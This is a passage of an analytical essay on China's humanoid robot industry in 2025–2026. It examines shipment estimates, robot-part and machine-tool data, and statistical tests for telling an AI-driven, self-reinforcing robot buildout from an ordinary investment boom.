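Small makers could account for the gap between 13,000 and 18,000 robots. China had more than 140 humanoid manufacturers in 2025, according to its industry ministry. Omdia's figures leave fewer than 3,000 robots for all makers except AgiBot and Unitree, or an average of about 20 for each of the other Chinese firms, even if foreign makers shipped none. Another 36 robots per firm would close the gap, and few researchers can check the deliveries of 140 companies closely enough to detect a difference that small.

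Parts data cannot yet narrow this range. Laifual's prospectus implies that Chinese humanoids used about 154,000 strain wave gears in 2025. That would be enough for 31,000 robots at five gears each, or 7,700 at 20. Distinguishing 13,000 robots from 18,000 would require knowing whether the average robot had 12 gears or nine. The gear estimate may also not be independent, because the consultancy behind it could have multiplied a robot count by an assumed number of gears per robot.

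A part that every humanoid uses exactly once, such as a main controller, would be a better indicator than gears, which don't work for the industry as a whole. Joyson makes main controllers for robots and supplies AgiBot, according to The Paper. A robot maker can't ship more robots than the controllers it has bought or made, so its shipment figures would be easier to check if controller suppliers published their deliveries by customer. Gears could provide a similar check on a single company whose robot design is known.

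### Who buys them

Industrial and commercial users received more than 70% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to Smart Analytics Global. Combined with its shipment totals, these shares imply that shipments to those users rose from about 2,600 robots to more than 13,000. Shipments for all other uses, such as research, education and entertainment, roughly doubled. Customers in China took over 85% of the total.

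A sale to a factory does not mean the robot replaced a worker or earned back its price. Morgan Stanley found that many of the orders placed in China in 2025, which totalled more than 2 billion yuan, came from state-owned companies that wanted the robots for power plants, data centres or entertainment. These buyers may be testing the technology or following government policy. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology at the think tank New America, said that most humanoids still perform for an audience and struggle in unpredictable surroundings. Factories already have robotic arms for many repetitive jobs.

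Some companies have far more capacity than orders. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai start-up, had about 1,000 orders by June 2026 and had built a few hundred robots, but said it could deliver 5,000 that year. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) describes an industry whose mass production has outpaced proven demand. Makers are cutting prices and many still lose money (Li, 2026, *China's humanoid robot race, Part 2*), although Unitree made a profit of over 278 million yuan in 2025.

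Some claims of demand were false. In June 2026, BYD denied online reports that it planned to put 20,000 of its own humanoids to work by the end of the year, more than were shipped worldwide in the first half. The story was plausible enough to spread because BYD is developing a humanoid.

### Early evidence or a bet

The suppliers Goldman visited were right that humanoid production would grow quickly. Shipments nearly quadrupled within a year, and Goldman's smooth growth path to 2035 implied about 25,000 robots in 2026, fewer than Smart Analytics Global expects in the second half of that year alone. Factories also cost money, so building one is better evidence of what a company expects than issuing a forecast.

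But the suppliers' expansion gave little early warning of the boom. GGII estimates that Chinese humanoid shipments had already grown more than sevenfold in 2025, so the boom was visible in robot counts before Goldman's visits. The largest expansion plans were also a poor guide to which robot makers would ship the most. AgiBot and Unitree made three-quarters of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, while Tuopu, which had planned a project for a million robots, sold enough actuators for a few hundred.

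Share prices gave companies a reason to announce capacity whether or not they expected to fill it. An index of Chinese humanoid stocks had risen about 35% in 2025 before Goldman published its findings. Tuopu and Joyson shares briefly rose more than 5% when reports of the Tesla inspections appeared in September 2026. Tuopu's representative knew nothing of an inspection that same day.

High share prices also make factories cheap to finance. 中财网 reported a broker's target price of 427 yuan for Leaderdrive, which would value the company at about 78 billion yuan, more than 400 times the broker's profit forecast for 2026. At that price, Leaderdrive could pay for its entire 1.4-billion-yuan plant by issuing new shares worth less than 2% of the company. By September 2026 it had postponed the plant, though it held roughly enough cash and short-term investments to cover the cost. Its shareholders still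 approved a Hong Kong listing that month, partly to fund more capacity. Raising money while investors are enthusiastic makes sense even if the company is unsure when it will need the capacity.

Public money also encourages suppliers to build capacity before they have orders. Wuxi's high-tech district has set up a 3-billion-yuan fund for AI industries, and RobotToday reports research subsidies for joints and hands. The Chinese government has also warned of a bubble in humanoids. This makes a new plant weaker evidence of expected sales, although it doesn't show that any particular supplier built one because of a subsidy.

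Both explanations could be true of Tuopu, which may sincerely expect a humanoid boom and also benefit from saying so. Its sales should help distinguish the two explanations in 2027, when the larger deliveries are due. At 30,000 yuan per robot, actuators for 10,000 humanoids would bring in 300 million yuan, more than twenty times its robot revenue in the first half of 2026.

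## Telling a self-reinforcing robot buildout from an ordinary boom

If the large deliveries that Tuopu expects in 2027 arrived on time, there would be more humanoids. But if they all carried boxes in warehouses, the next batch would take just as long to build. An industrial explosion requires that some of the robots help make more robots, parts and factories, so that the next ones are built faster.

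### Three stages and the first doubling

Forethought divides the process into three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, for example through phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI follow each task and give advice. Forethought estimates that workers could become twice as productive and that better-run firms could triple output again. People leaving office jobs could also double the number of manual workers. Together these multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds down to a one-time gain of about 10. In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the workers and can make more of themselves without help. In the third, nanotechnology, very small machines build things, and their size lets them copy themselves faster.

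Reducer data are relevant mainly to the robot stage, for which Forethought estimates an initial doubling time of about a year. One estimate starts from American manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note gives both figures in billions, but the ratio is the same.) If all that value were new machines and factories, manufacturing could reproduce its capital in about two years. Forethought expects AI management to make the capital two to four times as productive, which would cut the time to a year or less.

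The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. A robot that works day and night at twice the average speed does the work of six people. At $40,000 per person, that work is worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months. But the robots would also have to build new factories, and building them in a hurry is expensive, which raises the doubling time to between one and two years. Replacing human engineers and managers with cheap AI labour might then halve it. Forethought trusts this method less. Its appendix also ends with an initial doubling time of "a few years", so the one-year figure is rough.

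*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also estimates a doubling time of about a year. Binder used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it also manufactured its own workers. Allowing for construction delays, output still doubles in well under two years. If half the output goes to consumers, it doubles every 20 months. Binder and Forethought both use American data on how much capital industry needs, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) goes further, calling a doubling time measured in months plausible.

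### What parts data would have to show

A doubling time of T months means annual growth of 2^(12/T) − 1.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Case |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 12% | Most recent doubling of the world's robots |
| 2 years | 41% | US manufacturing capital, before Forethought's adjustments |
| 20 months | 52% | Binder, with half of output reinvested |
| 1 year | 100% | Main estimate of both Forethought and Binder |
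| 5 months | 428% | Humanoid payback, before the cost of new factories |

These rates describe the number of robots in existence, and parts output would have to jump before it could grow at the same rate. Doubling the world's five million factory robots in a year would take five million new ones, more than eight times the number installed in 2025. At six joints each, the new robots would need 30 million reducers, but Denain and Rivière's figures for the three types add up to about 17 million a year. Reducer makers would therefore have to expand a great deal before a one-year doubling could start, and that expansion should be visible in their output.

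Fast growth alone is not enough to identify a self-reinforcing buildout. Forethought points out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. Denain and Rivière estimate that a demand shock could bring the doubling time of factory robot arms to 10 to 16 months with people still running everything.

Japanese machine-tool orders are now growing nearly that fast. They rose 25.3% in January, according to JMTBA's *2026年1月分工作機械受注確報及び受注関連状況について* (2026), and 52.8% in June, according to dpa-AFX's *Japan Machine Tool Orders Surge 52.8%* (2026). *〈工作機械受注〉夏枯れかき消し絶好調継続､8月は前年比164.7％で過去2位の1978億円､外需は過去最高を更新* (宇都宮, 2026) attributes a 64.7% rise in August to demand from AI, robots and semiconductors. *＜5分でわかる工作機械トレンド＞9月は過去最高の受注額､｢年間2兆円達成｣に王手も浮上する｢AI過剰投資｣の懸念* (徳田, 2026) reports that orders rose 60% in September to a record ¥223.2 billion, and describes fears of over-investment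 in AI. At 60% a year, orders double in just under 18 months, a doubling time within the range that Forethought and Binder calculate for self-replicating machines.

### A boom and a buildout, month by month

Take two invented series for parts output, both starting at 100 and growing at a rate of 70% a year. The boom keeps that rate for twelve months and then falls as fast as it rose. In the buildout, growth speeds up as robots become easier to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles, and uses three doublings for a learning curve like that of the whole economy. If parts output follows the same rule, its growth rate is proportional to the cube root of its level, which gives

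output in month t = 100 ÷ (1 − gt/3)³

where g is the starting growth rate of 0.0442 a month. The doubling time shrinks from 15.7 months at the start to 12.9 after one year and 10.1 after two. (The formula reaches infinity in month 68, so it can only describe the early years.)

| Month | Boom | Buildout | Buildout above boom | Boom, change on year | Buildout, change on year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
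| 3 | 114 | 115 | 0% | | |
| 6 | 130 | 132 | 1% | | |
| 9 | 149 | 153 | 3% | | |
| 12 | 170 | 179 | 5% | +70% | +79% |
| 13 | 163 | 189 | 16% | +56% | +81% |
| 14 | 156 | 200 | 29% | +42% | +83% |
| 15 | 149 | 212 | 42% | +30% | +85% |
| 16 | 142 | 224 | 57% | +19% | +87% |
| 17 | 136 | 238 | 74% | +9% | +89% |
| 18 | 130 | 252 | 93% | 0% | +91% |
| 24 | 100 | 371 | 271% | −41% | +107% |

A self-reinforcing buildout and an ordinary boom look almost the same for the first year. By month 12, acceleration has made the buildout only 5% larger, or 3% if the growth rate takes five doublings to double. The gap would reach 25% only with the fastest learning in Forethought's range, where the growth rate takes one doubling to double. The two series diverge when the boom turns down, but even then the boom's year-on-year growth rate, the figure statistics offices usually announce, stays positive until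 month 18.

Real data are noisier than this. Foreign orders for Japanese machine tools, which JMTBA publishes monthly, give a realistic noise level. Their year-on-year growth in 2025 ranged from 0.3% in June to 23.6% in November, and the month-to-month changes in that growth rate had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the errors in different months are independent, each monthly reading is off by about 3%. The same calculation for orders from China, using January to October figures from JMTBA (2025), gives about 7%. Some of the variation came from real changes in orders, so these estimates are rather high for JMTBA's data, but a single parts maker's orders could easily be noisier.

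The next table shows when the evidence would exceed three standard errors, a strict threshold that suits someone who checks every month. The reversal column compares the change since month 12 on the two paths. The acceleration column uses a test of whether a curve fitted to the logarithm of all readings since the start bends upwards.

| Error in a monthly reading | Boom's reversal is clear | Buildout's acceleration is clear |
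|---|---|---|
| 3% | Month 14 | Month 23 |
| 7% | Month 15 | Month 30 |

An analyst could rule out a buildout within two or three months of the peak, but would need about two years or more to confirm one. By then, parts output would have multiplied by 3.5 in the less noisy case and by 5.8 in the noisier one. Publication delays would lengthen both waits. Before confirmation, a series that has neither reversed nor clearly accelerated could still be a long boom.

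In October 2026, year-on-year growth in Japan's machine-tool orders fell from 60% to 42.5%, according to dpa-AFX's *Japan Machine Tool Orders Rise 42.5%* (2026). If each monthly order total has a 3% error, the change in growth rate has an error of about 10 points, so this 17.5-point drop could still be chance. The comparison month, October 2025, was also unusually strong, with foreign orders 13% higher than the month before.

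### Signs that combine several series

Waiting for the trend in a single series to change takes too long, so other evidence is needed. The easiest thing to check is whether growth outlasts a stock cycle. The upswings in the two past booms in reducer orders lasted at most about 18 months, so two years of rising output would be unusual. Harmonic Drive Systems' quarterly orders and sales, JARA's quarterly robot figures and China's monthly robot output can all be used for this check. The steep rise in Japanese gear orders began in April 2026, so it cannot pass a two-year test before spring 2028. Passing would still not prove much, because robot sales also more than doubled in the five years to 2017.

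A simultaneous rise in reducers, servo motors, screws and controllers would rule out a switch from one kind of gear to another. Averaging the four series also reduces noise. If each has an error of 7% and the errors are independent, the average has an error of 3.5%. But robot makers stock up on all their parts for the same reasons, so the errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the average still has an error of 5.5%. No published index combines these parts, and companies mostly include servo motor orders in their totals without listing them separately, so an analyst would have to build an index from company reports.

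Correlation also limits how much a second sign can reduce false alarms. In the earlier example of a series that jumps in 20% of ordinary years, about one alarm in five was true. Requiring a second, independent sign with the same false-alarm rate would raise that share to 57%. If the second sign accompanies half of the false alarms because the same boom moves both, the share rises to only 34%. The useful signs are therefore those that an ordinary boom would not change.

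Parts output per worker should rise when robots replace workers, but it also rises in an ordinary boom as idle factories fill. If Leaderdrive had filled its unused capacity in 2025 with the same staff, output per worker would have risen by 47%. Binder expects high prices to draw more people into factories in the early years of a self-reinforcing buildout, so the ratio might rise slowly at first. It is also hard to track, because listed gear makers report sales and staff numbers but there is no regular public series of gears made per worker. Prices would not distinguish a buildout from a boom either, since Binder also expects investors to bid up the cost of machinery before mass production brings it down.

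The most direct measure of the feedback is the share of robots sold to makers of robots, parts and machine tools. No one publishes this series, though trade associations could create one by adding a customer category, so for now there are only announcements. Schaeffler, which makes gears for humanoids, plans to have 1,000 to 2,000 humanoids in its own factories by 2032, starting with a test phase from December 2026 to June 2027, according to eWeek's *Schaeffler Eyes 1,000+ Humanoid Robots Across Global Factories by 2032*. Some of them will start by handling boxes, and even 2,000 over six years would be about 330 a year, under 1% of humanoid shipments at the pace of early 2026.

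The share of robots used to make more robots would have to include more than the robots used in final assembly. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. Replacing all 120,000 with one humanoid each would take 1.2% of a year's output. Assembly could therefore become fully automatic with little change in who buys robots. If gears or factory buildings were the bottleneck, growth would not be much faster either. A large and rising share would mean that robots were also making gears, machine tools and buildings.

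### Orders for the machines that make the parts

Reducer makers can't expand for long without more machine tools, and their machine tool orders should distinguish a buildout from a boom more clearly than parts output does. Suppose a reducer maker has 100 grinding machines and replaces ten a year. To keep up with the boom in the first table, it orders 80 machines in the first year, 70 to expand and ten as replacements. In the second year it needs no extra machines and orders ten at most. To keep up with the buildout, it orders about 90 in the first year and about 200 in the second.

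The orders also come early. Machinery Market describes a large thread and rotor grinder that its British maker is building during 2026 to ship in early 2027. The machine will cut compressor-type screw rotors, not robot screws, but if gear grinders take about as long to deliver, their orders would come many months before the gears they make.

Manufacturers tend to buy machine tools late in an upturn. *Upstream Volatility in the Supply Chain* (Anderson, Fine and colleagues, 1995) found that the American machine-tool industry led manufacturing into recessions but lagged at the start of recoveries, because customers waited until they were sure of the recovery. The industry's orders could change by more than 50% from one year to the next, while GDP growth usually stayed within a range of a few percentage points. Machine-tool orders are therefore a poor early signal but better as confirmation,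 since a company that has waited for proof of demand presumably expects the demand to last.

Published figures on machine tool orders are too broad to show how much makers of reducers or screws are ordering. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA) splits domestic orders by customer industry. In January 2026, general machinery makers ordered ¥12.0 billion, carmakers ¥6.6 billion, and the electrical and precision industries ¥5.2 billion. Domestic customers placed only 22% of all orders.

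Springer Professional reports that German output of grinding, honing, lapping and polishing machines fell 15% to €626 million in January to September 2025. Exports fell 25% and domestic sales rose 33%. Humanoid production grew several-fold that year, but the German figures did not reflect the growth in robot parts. Gear makers may have bought their grinders in Japan or China, or their purchases may have been too small to offset weak demand elsewhere.

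Grinders are also only some of the machines used to make robot gears. *Pioneering grinding technologies at grindinghub*, from the German machine-tool association VDW, describes grinding equipment for humanoid joints and drives. But a brochure from the machine maker EMAG lists other ways to cut the flexible cup of a strain wave gear, including hobbing, which forms the teeth with a rotating cutter. For cycloidal gears, it lists only turning and grinding. Grinder orders would therefore be a better indicator of capacity for RV reducers, which use cycloidal gears, than for strain wave gears.

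### Automation without more reducers

All these signs assume that an industrial explosion would use robots with precision joints. In AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that it probably would not. Factories already do most repetitive work with simple machines that each make a single motion. For a product that takes 1,000 motions to make, one line of 1,000 simple devices can do the work of 1,000 general-purpose robots. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line makes 1,000 times as much per dollar. Designing such lines is now slow and expensive, but Drexler expects AI to take over the design while computer-controlled machine tools make the parts. At six reducers each, the 1,000 robots would need about 6,000, while the simple devices might need none.

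*The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped*, an article in the Foundation for American Innovation's publication Policy Gradients, predicts that AI will make better use of industrial robots. It explains that installation and setup account for most of a robot's cost, largely because every workpiece has to arrive in exactly the same position. Robots that can see and adapt would be cheaper to set up and could take on jobs such as sewing or wiring cars. Cheaper setup should increase sales of new arms, which would show up in reducer data. But software could also improve arms already in place. Making the world's five million factory robots 20% more useful would be like adding a million arms, or more than a year and a half of installations, without any new gears. A reader's comment on Forethought's note similarly suggests that AI could take over old factories and repurpose existing drones.

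Early gains from AI-directed human labour would be even harder to see in component data, since they might require little more than phones and sensors. They could also be mistaken for a self-reinforcing robot buildout. If AI advice doubled the output of existing gear factories and customers bought the gears, reducer output would double even though no robots helped make them.

A natural reply is that any physical expansion needs motors, drives and bearings. Policy Gradients supports part of this, arguing that almost any factory of the future will need joints, grippers and precision actuators, and that humanoid arms and industrial robots share components such as precision reducers. This is convincing for machines that must reach many positions, but weaker for Drexler's devices. Those would all need bearings or something similar, but one ordinary motor can drive several of them through a shared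 shaft, and others can run on compressed air.

But robots account for very little of the output of these more common parts. Doubling the output of factory arms would add 3.4 million joints a year. That is 20% of Denain and Rivière's total for precision reducers, but only about 3% of the roughly 100 million servo motors that their ceiling implies at 22 per humanoid. If each joint had ten bearings, the extra demand would be less than 0.2% of bearing output, even if that output were only 20 billion a year. An expansion based on simpler machines would have to be enormous to be noticeable in bearing output.

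Machine-tool orders are a better answer to Drexler, since his specialised machines would need machine tools to make their parts. Orders for all kinds of machinery would also include the finished machines. *Machinery Orders* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, describes a monthly survey that includes 280 machine makers. Its core series, which covers private orders excluding ships and power equipment, fell 0.3% in September 2026 to ¥1.0662 trillion, as News On Japan's *Japan's Machinery Orders Fall for First Time in Two Months* reports. Machine-tool orders rose 12% that month. The two can differ because the core series covers customers in Japan, while most machine-tool orders come from abroad. The figures suggest that the machine-tool boom does not extend to Japanese investment in general.

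Electricity use could serve as a check on all these routes except better use of what already exists, because new machines need power whether or not they contain a precision reducer. In Binder's simulation of the transition, power generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, or growth of 19% a year and then 41%. Data centres also need power, so the check would require separate consumption figures for data centres and factories.
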